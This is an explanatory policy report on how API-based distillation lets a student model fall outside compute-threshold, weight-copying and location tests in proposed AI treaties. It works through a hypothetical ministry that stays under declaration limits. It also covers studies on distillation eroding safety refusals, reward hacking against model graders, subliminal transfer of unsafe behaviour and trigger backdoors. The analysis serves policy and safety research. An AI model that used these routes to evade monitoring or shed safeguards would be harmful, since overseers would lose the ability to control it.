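# Model distillation through API access and the limits of treaty jurisdiction over AI

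## What distillation is and why a treaty based on computing power can miss it

Model distillation trains one artificial intelligence (AI) model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The idea dates to a 2006 academic paper and the name to 2015, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026). Distillation matters for international AI treaties because most proposed treaties would identify the models to control by their use of large amounts of computing power, and a student needs less computing power than its abilities would suggest.

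### Models, weights and APIs

The models at issue are mostly large language models, which take in text and produce more text. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers that the developer sets by training. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. During training, a computer runs the model on a vast set of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the outputs fit the examples slightly better. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for the run is the usual measure of how much computing power went into a model. After training, the weights are the valuable part, because anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model, alter it or pass it on.

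Some developers publish their models' weights, while others keep them private and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a query, the model runs on the company's chips, and only the answer comes back. A customer can do this millions of times without receiving the weights.

Distillation through an API turns the teacher model's answers into training examples. The student's developer sends the teacher many queries, stores the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. A developer that held the teacher's weights could also use the teacher's internal calculations, which USCC counts among the things one can distil, but an API customer has only the outputs. The student has its own weights, often far fewer than the teacher's, and usually remains weaker than the teacher.

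Most distillation is unremarkable. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic objects to other companies distilling its models without permission, but notes that laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for their customers. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, give the example of TinyBERT, which researchers distilled from BERT, an older language model 7.5 times its size. A treaty that banned all distillation would therefore ban a good deal of ordinary engineering. Measuring the computing power used to train the student would also reveal little about whether its developer owns the teacher, because the training run looks the same either way.

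### A ministry and its student

No international body has authority over AI models today. There are only proposals and a few national and regional laws that use similar ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and finds that they rely largely on controlling hardware. The most useful of the eight for this report is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty with commentary, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

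Suppose a treaty of this kind were in force and an agency applied it. States that have accepted the treaty are parties, and the rest are non-parties. A covered model is one the treaty applies to, and a declared model is a covered model that someone has reported to the agency.

A company, the provider, has trained a powerful model and sells access to it through an API. Its government, the provider state, is a party to the treaty. The company has declared the model, so the agency knows how much computing went into it and which facility holds the weights. The defence ministry of another state, the distilling state, wants a capable model of its own. Over some months it sends the API several million queries, keeps the answers and trains a student model on them. The training run uses a modest set of chips at an undeclared site and stays below the treaty's limit on computing.

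The student escapes the treaty, in the sense that it falls outside the rules. That implies nothing about motive. The ministry may have planned the whole thing around the treaty, or it may have chosen distillation because it was cheap and never given the treaty a thought. (Koopmanschap and Barten use "escape" more narrowly, for a monitored facility that breaks an agreement. No monitored facility need break anything here.)

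### Three tests for coverage

Proposals and laws usually use one of three tests to decide whether a model is covered: how much computing went into it, whether it uses a copy of declared weights, or where the chips are.

The most common test for whether a treaty covers a training run is how much computing power the run uses. The agency counts the floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run and applies the treaty if the total is above a set number, called the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would ban training above such a threshold worldwide, and *The Closing Window* (2026) relies on the same mechanism, taken from the draft by Scher and colleagues. The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes a threshold.

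Limits on FLOP are an indirect way to limit dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit models by what they can do, but that no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. An inspector can estimate computing power in advance, and it has tracked ability fairly well. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also treat the size of a training run as a stand-in for risk, though only "sometimes" a good one.

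The ministry's run is below the threshold, so the agency has no claim under this test. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, for instance, a state may conduct any training run under 10^22 FLOP without oversight or approval, because models trained at that scale with current methods have so far looked innocuous. Distillation makes it less safe to infer that a model is innocuous from the small size of its training run. The provider has already spent an enormous amount of computing on the teacher, and the student gets some of the benefit by training on the teacher's answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can reduce the computing needed by up to about tenfold.

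A student model is usually weaker than its teacher, so the treaty still holds back the strongest models. But the treaty exempts small training runs on the assumption that they produce weak models, and a student can be considerably stronger than other models trained with the same number of FLOP. How much stronger it is, and whether the difference is dangerous, depends on the case.

Even a strict treaty could leave powerful teachers to distil. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban the largest training runs, but it also aims to preserve access to existing AI applications. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the ban's threshold by mid-2025. Any of those that a company still served through an API could be a teacher.

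Under the copying test the agency follows the weights. A model is covered if it is a copy of declared weights or started out as one, even if somebody has altered it since. The clearest wording comes from a bill that never became law, California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos set out its definition of a "covered model derivative", which had four branches:

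1. an unmodified copy of a covered model;
2. a copy that a developer had modified after training by some means other than fine-tuning (further training on additional data);
3. a copy that a developer had fine-tuned with less than a stated amount of computing;
4. a copy that a developer had combined with other software.

All four begin with a copy of the model, which the ministry doesn't have. It has the provider's answers and its own weights, which may differ from the teacher's in number and arrangement. If it began with another company's published model, as it might well have done, the student is a derivative of that model. USCC similarly defines derivative models as models that developers modify from a base model. It is debatable whether "derivative" should also cover a student that shares no weights with its teacher. A treaty could include or exclude such a student, but a definition that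 requires a copy would exclude it.

Guarding the weights more closely does not help either. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to stop weights from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring of whatever runs inside. They also favour limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips, with the limit low enough to keep those chips from joining a large training run spread over several sites but high enough to let text answers through. These measures are sensible for their purpose, but a service that sells answers has to send answers out, and the ministry needs only those answers.

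The remaining test is location. Under this test, a treaty obliges each party to keep its AI chips in declared facilities, where inspectors can see what the chips are doing, and treats a large undeclared cluster as a violation whatever runs on it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training as the two violations that inspectors would need to detect. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility.

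They chose that size to fit the compute test. By their calculation, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the level at which training becomes illegal, which makes cheating on a small cluster impractical. The same chips would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts, in about a week. So a ministry that keeps to 16 chips and stays under 10^22 FLOP complies with both rules and doesn't have to declare its site.

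With more chips than that, the answer depends on whether the state is a party to the treaty. In a party state, the ministry would be breaking the location rule, and the agency's difficulty would be detecting the violation. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly think satellites reliably spot facilities of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the relevant size shrinks. A non-party state does not have to declare anything to the agency. The draft tries to keep AI chips from reaching such states, which may make the student harder to train but gives the agency no authority over it once it exists.

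Inspectors at the provider's facility would not notice much. Under the draft, their work starts with distinguishing training from inference, which is running a finished model to produce answers. Generating several million answers for a ministry is inference on a declared model in a declared building.

Some proposals go beyond these tests. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes small training runs more powerful, because they expect the compute threshold to erode otherwise. *The Closing Window* adds that if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, states would have to monitor inference too, including on small clusters able to run them. Such monitoring might detect the ministry using its student model, provided someone knew where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the policies in eight proposals. The closest to a check on API customers are licences for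 developers or users and identity checks by companies that rent out computing power, each of which appears in two proposals. Their survey covers only agreements that work through hardware, so it may undercount other ideas.

### Three versions of the example

The ministry can obtain the teacher model's answers in different ways, and the method matters when the agency looks for another basis for a claim.

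- In the unauthorised version, the ministry is in a foreign state and queries the teacher without permission. The provider does not sell to it, or would not if it knew who was asking.
- In the customer version, the same foreign ministry opens an account lawfully in its own name and pays its bills. The provider knows who it is, though perhaps not what it does with the answers.
- In the domestic version, the ministry belongs to the provider state and the provider cooperates. It supplies as many answers as the ministry wants but keeps the weights. (Had it handed over the weights, the ministry would hold a copy and the copying test would apply.)

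The three tests give the same results in every version because none of them depends on how the ministry got its answers. In the unauthorised version, however, the provider has a grievance, and probably its government does too, so the agency can expect help from both. In the customer version, the provider has sold a service and been paid, and any complaint depends on what the contract allowed.

Distillation is harder for a treaty to handle when it happens within one country. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party reports the large training runs in its own territory, and the agency starts from those reports. In the domestic case, the state responsible for reporting has trained the student model itself, with help from the one company that could have noticed the queries.

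## How a student model is trained from another model's answers

To train its student model, the ministry needs a starting model, a set of prompts, the provider's answers to them, a way to discard bad answers, a training run and a test. Researchers publish the methods, often with code and data, and university groups have done much of the work.

### From base model to finished student

The ministry would be unwise to train a model from scratch. A developer first pretrains a language model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, and the model gets most of its facts and general competence at this stage. Alibaba, Meta and others publish the weights of pretrained models, so the ministry can download one as its base model and do only the fine-tuning.

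Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and weights for *s1*, which makes it a convenient example of the remaining steps. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, and gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half were maths problems from websites, and the rest included Stanford's PhD qualifying exams in probability and brain-teasers from interviews for trading jobs. They sent each question to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking through its API and stored the question, Gemini's reasoning and its answer.

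They then discarded nearly all of it. They dropped questions on which the API had failed or the formatting was broken, which left 51,581. They ran two Qwen models on the rest and removed every question that either could already solve, which left 24,496. Finally they sampled across subjects, favouring questions with long reasoning, until they had 1,000. A third company's model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded the answers and sorted the questions by subject. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the answers in the final set were correct. They kept the wrong answers because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. By contrast, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its own reasoning set in 2025, it sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones.

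Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights to make the stored reasoning and answers more probable, given the questions. Muennighoff and colleagues did this in 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that would not have to be declared under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can make the job even smaller, because the developer freezes the base model and trains only a small set of added weights. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) describes a protocol that trains students this way on 4,000 teacher answers.

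In the last step, the developer tests the student, asks the API for more examples of the kinds of question it still gets wrong, and trains it again. This improves the student up to a point. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) built training data around students' failures and then varied the amount. Increasing the data from 16,500 to 88,900 examples raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, from 71.8% to 79.7% across five benchmarks, but the last two increases added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a stronger base for this purpose, rose only from 77.9% to 80.6%.

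### What the sampled text leaves out

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then uses the probabilities to draw one token, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. An API customer usually sees the drawn tokens but not the probabilities.

Classical distillation uses the probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues set out the method in 2015 for image classifiers, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes it as transferring the teacher's whole predictive distribution through a "temperature-softened" loss. If the teacher's logit for token i is z_i, its softened probability at temperature T is

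$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At T = 1 these are the teacher's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T flattens them, so that unlikely tokens count for more. The student computes its own probabilities q_i(T) in the same way, and training minimises the cross-entropy between the two:

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_i p_i(T)\,\log q_i(T)$$

This cross-entropy loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Many accounts, including *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), write the loss as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The two differ only by a term that depends on the teacher alone, so minimizing either one trains the student the same way.

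An API customer has a prompt x and the tokens y_1, y_2 and so on of one sampled answer. The best it can do directly is ordinary fine-tuning on that text, known as sequence-level distillation, which *SODA* (2026) calls the dominant approach when only text is available:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The customer trains the student as if the teacher had given a probability of 1 to the token it returned and 0 to every other token. A one-token example shows what information this loses. The prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and the vocabulary has only four words to keep the arithmetic short.

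| Next word | Teacher | Teacher at T = 2 | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.900 | 0.677 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Sydney | 0.080 | 0.202 | 0.080 | 0.001 |
| Melbourne | 0.019 | 0.098 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| banana | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.080 |

Student A matches the teacher exactly, while Student B has the probabilities of Sydney and banana swapped. When the API returns "Canberra", as it will nine times in ten, the loss on that text is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, for both students, so it does not reveal B's error. With the full distribution at T = 1, Student A's loss is 0.379 and Student B's is 0.725, so training would push B to raise the probability of Sydney and lower that of banana. Practitioners call this information about the relative probabilities of wrong answers dark knowledge, and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* identifies its absence as the drawback of distilling through an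 API.

The customer can estimate some of the missing probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. Over a thousand draws, "Sydney" would come up about 80 times and "banana" about once. This costs a thousand times as much, and it fails if the sampling settings always select the most likely word. Developers mostly accept the loss and ask more, different questions, since a long answer contains thousands of tokens and each is a training example.

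*SODA* describes one of the cleverer ways to use text, generative adversarial distillation, which trains a second model to score the teacher's answers above the student's and trains the student to raise its own score. It brought little improvement in the one head-to-head comparison below.

### Reasoning, tool use, grades and tasks

The loss function does not specify what the training text should contain, and the choice of text makes a large difference. On maths problems, a student learns much more from a chain of thought, the written intermediate reasoning that a model produces before its answer, than from the answer alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on the output of three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student scored 0.76% before fine-tuning and 3.43% after training on questions and answers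 alone. With chains of thought it reached 51.75% (Gemini 3 Flash), 53.57% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 54.78% (GPT-5.4 mini). The starting score is suspiciously low, so part of the gain may come from learning to lay out an answer in a form that the grader accepts. On MATH, a harder set, chains of thought helped much less. The student scored 11.25% with answers alone and between 12.09% and 16.33% with chains of thought.

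Providers can hide a model's reasoning and show a summary instead. *The Distillation Game* found that summaries carried less information than full traces but still improved the student. A customer can also ask the model to write out its reasoning again, as Anthropic alleges DeepSeek did with Claude.

For tasks that take many steps, the useful training text is a record of the teacher doing the job: each search or command, what came back, and what the teacher did next. A model that works this way is called an agent. Copying such records has a weakness known from robotics that is not specific to language. The student trains only on situations the teacher reached, and the teacher seldom reaches the bad situations that a weaker model gets into. If the student has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and cannot recover from one, it loses about half a step on average over 10 steps, but about 37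 over 100. If it could recover at once, it would lose one step over 100. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which dates from 2011. The student acts, and the teacher is then asked what it would have done in the situations the student reached. Error then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. An API customer can do this too, but each correction requires a query.

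A teacher can also grade. The student produces several answers to a question, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the better answers more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's account of the reasoning model of that name, gives the rule for turning scores r into a training signal:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four answers score 8, 6, 5 and 5, the mean is 6, the standard deviation is about 1.22, and the signals are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the last two.

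DeepSeek graded maths answers by checking the final number and code by running the program. It avoided using a model as grader for these because a model under heavy reinforcement learning tends to find answers that score well with a model grader without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. For general helpfulness, it used its own DeepSeek-V3 to compare pairs of answers, four times per pair, and kept the 66,000 pairs on which the averaged scores differed clearly. It trained a separate reward model on those pairs, which represent 264,000 judgments, and used that model for grading from then on. A ministry that bought a similar number of judgments through an API could train its own reward model on them, close its account and continue training.

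Distillation is harder to define when the teacher model grades the student's answers. The student then trains on its own text and the teacher's scores, so the training data need not contain any of the teacher's text. A treaty that defined distillation as training on another model's text would not cover this method, but one that referred to the model's outputs probably would.

A strong model can also write the many tasks with checkable solutions that reinforcement learning needs. Anthropic says the traffic it objects to has two purposes, collecting responses and generating "tens of thousands of unique tasks."

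A student can learn from a teacher without being trained to copy its text. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (late 2026), the student consults a stronger model during long tasks, and the researchers keep the successful runs. The student later attempts the same tasks alone, while a second copy of it, which can see the successful run, scores each token the first copy produces. Training uses the difference between the two copies' probabilities, along with a reward for finishing the task.

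*D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026) describes a method that uses no training. It compares how the teacher and student behave on the same tasks and turns the lessons into a document that the student receives each time it works. On spreadsheet tasks, a simulated household and chess puzzles, the document closed 75% to 95% of the gap between student and teacher. Because the student's weights don't change, there is no training run for a compute threshold to measure, and the result is an ordinary downloaded model with a set of instructions.

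### How much ability transfers

In 2023, student models seemed to gain little ability from training on another model's answers. Several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, producing models such as Alpaca and Vicuna, and people who chatted with them were impressed. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models of this kind and found that they had picked up ChatGPT's style far better than its abilities. *Can LLMs be Fooled?* (2024) lists factuality, coding and problem solving as the areas where these models fell short.

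Since then, base models have improved greatly, and teachers now produce long chains of reasoning, which the imitators of 2023 mostly lacked. Developers also use distillation to teach skills with checkable answers. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to what the ministry could manage today in mathematics, for example, though some of it has held up better in other areas.

A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published one of the first strong results in 2024. OpenAI showed customers only a summary of the chain of thought of its reasoning model o1-mini, so the group prompted the model to expand the summary into something like the original. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 72 billion weights on tens of thousands of these chains for mathematical problems. The student beat OpenAI's o1-preview on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school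 students. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the teacher, o1-mini, also beats o1-preview on the AIME, so the result doesn't show that the student overtook its teacher.

In *s1*, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised the base model's score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%. The student's score rose to 56.7% when software stopped it from finishing and added the word "Wait" so that it kept reasoning. Gemini, the teacher, scored 60.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, fine-tuning raised the score from 49.0% to 56.6%, and adding "Wait" raised it to 59.6%. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on the AIME, against 50.0% for the chosen thousand under the same settings. That is a difference of one problem on a 30-problem exam, and small differences in AIME scores deserve little weight anywhere in this literature. The choice of examples did seem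 to matter, since a thousand picked at random gave 36.7%.

Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that the base model already acquired the ability to reason during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on a thousand examples "just activates it". If they are right, most of the student's abilities came from a base model that its developer chose to publish, and the teacher's answers helped bring them out. That would weaken any claim that the student derives from the teacher.

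DeepSeek's distilled models of 2025 point the other way, at least in part. The company fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from its work on DeepSeek-R1, some 600,000 of them reasoning. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it had no API to contend with, but it trained the students on text alone, just as an API customer would. It reported these scores, in per cent:

| Base model of the student | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
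|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, code and science. That model scored 47.0% on the AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled one. Someone else might have got better results from reinforcement learning. But a gap of more than 25 points from the same starting weights is hard to reconcile with the idea that a teacher only brings out abilities the base model already has, since reinforcement learning should bring them out too.

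*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher. The teacher was available only as text through the API, and the method used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. The student's score rose from 24.2% to 65.0% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, and from 20.8% to 58.8% on the 2025 exam. On two rounds of a harder university-run competition, it rose from 10.4% to 31.7% and from 7.1% to 41.7%. The adversarial method described earlier gained only 3.4 points on the 2024 AIME. The starting scores were measured with Qwen3-4B's built-in reasoning mode switched off, so some of the improvement may be ability the model already had in that mode.

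The same student improved little outside mathematics. It gained 0.8 points on GPQA Diamond, 1.6 on a set of medical conversations and 0.1 on a test of following instructions. It started above 83% on the last two, so it had little left to gain there, but it started at 35.7% on GPQA and had plenty of room to improve.

### What depends on the base model

Doing well on GPQA takes a lot of scientific knowledge, and a small model can store only so many facts. DeepSeek's table is consistent with this. The smallest student solved more than a quarter of the AIME problems but did little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student was the best of the six on GPQA but only second best on the AIME. A few thousand or even a few hundred thousand answers can teach a student how to work through problems, but they contain only the facts that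 happened to come up.

A student's size also limits how much it gains from more elaborate answers. *AgentArk* (2026) distilled teams of cooperating agents, all running on one Qwen model, into single students. A student with 8 billion weights kept improving as the teams grew. One with 0.6 billion gained nothing from teams of more than five agents and sometimes got worse, which the paper attributes to the student's limited capacity. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, tested whether reasoning traces, which are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary answers, justify the extra computing. They had one teacher answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. With the same amount of computing, a developer could train a larger student on the short answers, and that usually gave better results. Reasoning traces were better only on open-ended tasks and for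 students with 7 billion weights or more.

The evidence that abilities transfer from teacher to student is weakest for long tasks. Developers now train the leading models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes mistakes thousands of times and practises recovering from them. An API customer sees only the result of this training. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that a student can approach its teacher's benchmark scores without acquiring this ability to recover, though it is still unsettled how much that holds rivals back. According to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, a student with 4 billion weights typically lacks the basic competence for realistic web tasks, so its developers cannot rely on it to improve by learning from its own attempts.

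Policy writers disagree about how much distillation improves a student model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, holds that developers who use a stronger model's answers at every stage of training make faster and larger gains than they could alone. It also points out that other developers can then distil freely from the student. The ministry could therefore benefit from a closed teacher through someone else's published model, without opening an account with the teacher's provider. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, says it is uncertain how much capability transfers, though he regards the practice as a serious problem. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict anything.

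The experiments support a position between these. A capable base model can learn much of a teacher's skill at problems with checkable answers from a surprisingly small amount of text. The student's broad knowledge depends mainly on the base model. The public evidence is too thin to show how well skill at long, messy work transfers, and the companies best placed to know have reasons to keep quiet or to exaggerate.

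### Whether the teacher's safeguards carry over

Developers of commercial models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep these safeguards. One reason to expect this is that the ministry collects useful answers to useful questions from the teacher, so its training data may contain no refusals. The base model may have had its own safety training, but *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites several earlier findings that fine-tuning can erode such training even when the new data is harmless.

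Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, sent 48,000 medical questions from public datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and used 25,000 of the harmless exchanges to fine-tune a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion weights. The work ran on one chip and cost about $12. They then gave the models 50 handwritten prompts asking for dangerous things, such as a forged prescription, and used automatic moderation to judge the replies. The student model gave unsafe answers to 86% of the prompts, compared with 66% for Meditron-7B, the teacher, and 46% for LLaMA-3 before fine-tuning.

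The student did worse than both its teacher and its base model. But the teacher failed two prompts in three, so it had little safety to pass on. The test was also small, at 50 prompts, and fine-tuning on harmless medical text from any source might have caused some of the decline. A study of a well-guarded commercial teacher would be more relevant to the ministry's case.

Other measurements are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced toxic text somewhat more often (20.3% against 17.7%) and stereotyped text about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). They leaked private information less often (5.1% against 22.4% in one test). On some of these measures, distillation did less damage than other ways of adding reasoning to a model, so it is too strong to say that distillation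 generally strips out safeguards.

A student can also pick up its teacher's bad habits. In 2025 researchers reported that a student can acquire traits of its teacher from data unrelated to those traits, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that this result left open how the effect grows as the teacher becomes less safe. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested the effect in agents. Even after the researchers filtered the training data, the students behaved unsafely more often, by 34.3 percentage points in one setting and 20.0 in another, though the results varied widely between training runs.

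Hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger seems to transfer less well. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the teachers had a planted habit of refusing when a trigger appeared, and did so almost every time. Students trained on sampled text picked up little of this habit, while students trained on the teacher's full probabilities could pick up a good deal more. The information missing from an API protects the student in this case, but it does not protect against ordinary mistakes in the same way. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passes on a teacher's errors out of proportion to the rest of its behaviour, and that this effect grows as the student relies more heavily on the teacher.

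A developer can deliberately train a student to be safe. *Can Native Safety Travel?* distils safety from a small teacher that had it built into its pretraining into students as large or larger. The ministry might not bother, or might prefer a model that refuses nothing. An agency could not tell from paperwork whether the student was safe. The provider's model having passed its safety tests would be little evidence about the student, and *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors* suggests that even an inspector who read every stored answer could miss an unsafe habit. It recommends testing the behaviour of both the teacher and the student, which an agency could do only if it had access to the student.

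## How much computing the student needs and how rules count it

To test the ministry's student, an agency would need a rule requiring the ministry to hand it over. In most proposals, that rule depends on FLOP. A few numbers are enough to estimate the FLOP of a distillation run.

### The distillation run

During training, each token passes through the model forwards, to get a prediction, and then backwards, to work out how each weight should change. The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter (each weight), one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many. So

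$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens} \times \text{passes over the data}$$

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use a small part of their weights for any one token, so only active parameters count. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion for each token.

The ministry sends several million queries, but take a larger number to be safe: 16 million, which is what Anthropic alleges three Chinese developers together sent to its Claude models. Assume that each exchange, question and answer together, comes to 2,000 tokens, and that the student has 50 billion active parameters. That makes 32 billion tokens, and one pass over them takes

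$$6 \times (5\times10^{10}) \times (3.2\times10^{10}) = 9.6\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk (10^25) and a ten-thousandth of the threshold in New York's and California's laws (10^26). In practice an H100 manages perhaps 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, or 40% of its peak. Sixteen of them would finish in about 17 days, and at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour the ministry would pay about $13,000. (Scher and colleagues, who assume peak speed, would put it at about a week.)

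Every input here is a guess, so it is worth seeing how far the answer moves.

| Assumptions | Training FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 million exchanges, 2,000 tokens each, 50 billion active parameters, one pass | 9.6 × 10^21 |
| Same, but three passes | 2.9 × 10^22 |
| Same as the first row, but 10,000 tokens per exchange, to allow for long chains of thought | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Same as the first row, but 500 billion active parameters | 9.6 × 10^22 |
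| All three changes together | 1.4 × 10^24 |

Even the last row is a seventh of 10^25 FLOP, and it describes a very large student that the ministry would struggle to run. The first row is more likely to be too high than too low. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples for its distilled models. At an assumed 5,000 tokens each, one pass over them takes 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP for the largest student, which had 70 billion weights. Low-rank adaptation mainly saves memory. It would reduce the computing by at most about a third, since the text still has to go through the whole model in both directions.

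The other way to estimate training computing is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and by how long they ran. The European Commission (2025) covers both methods in an annex to its guidelines for general-purpose AI models. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned *s1* on 16 H100s for 26 minutes. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP a second, so the run took no more than 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

Reinforcement learning takes more compute, because the student has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. Generating takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token and training takes 6, for a total of 8. If the student makes 5 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, that adds 2 × 10^22 FLOP, twice as much as the distillation run. The number of attempts has no natural limit, but to reach 10^25 FLOP the ministry would need 500 times as many, which would keep 10,000 H100s busy for about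 a month. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a cluster that size.

### The base model

None of this counts the computing used to pretrain the base model that the ministry downloaded. Some developers publish their models' size and number of pretraining tokens, so the same formula can estimate it. The Llama figure below agrees with the one Meta published, and the others are estimates from the formula.

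| Base model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining FLOP | One pass over the ministry's 32 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^21 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba, 2024) | 32 billion | up to 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^21 |
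| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^22 |

Llama 3.1 405B is above 10^25 and the other three are below it. None of them is near 10^26. In every row, the distillation run uses about 0.2% as much computing as the pretraining run. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the base model, because active parameters appear in both numbers and cancel, leaving 32 billion tokens divided by roughly 15 trillion. With 10,000 tokens per exchange and three passes, distillation would add about 3%. It can therefore put a student over a threshold only if the base model was already just below it.

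If a rule counts pretraining, the ministry's choice of base model determines whether its student exceeds the threshold, and the number of answers it buys hardly matters. These four models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since published stronger ones, some of which probably took more computing to train. Once somebody publishes a model above 10^26, every student built on it will also be above 10^26 under such a rule, however little fine-tuning it receives.

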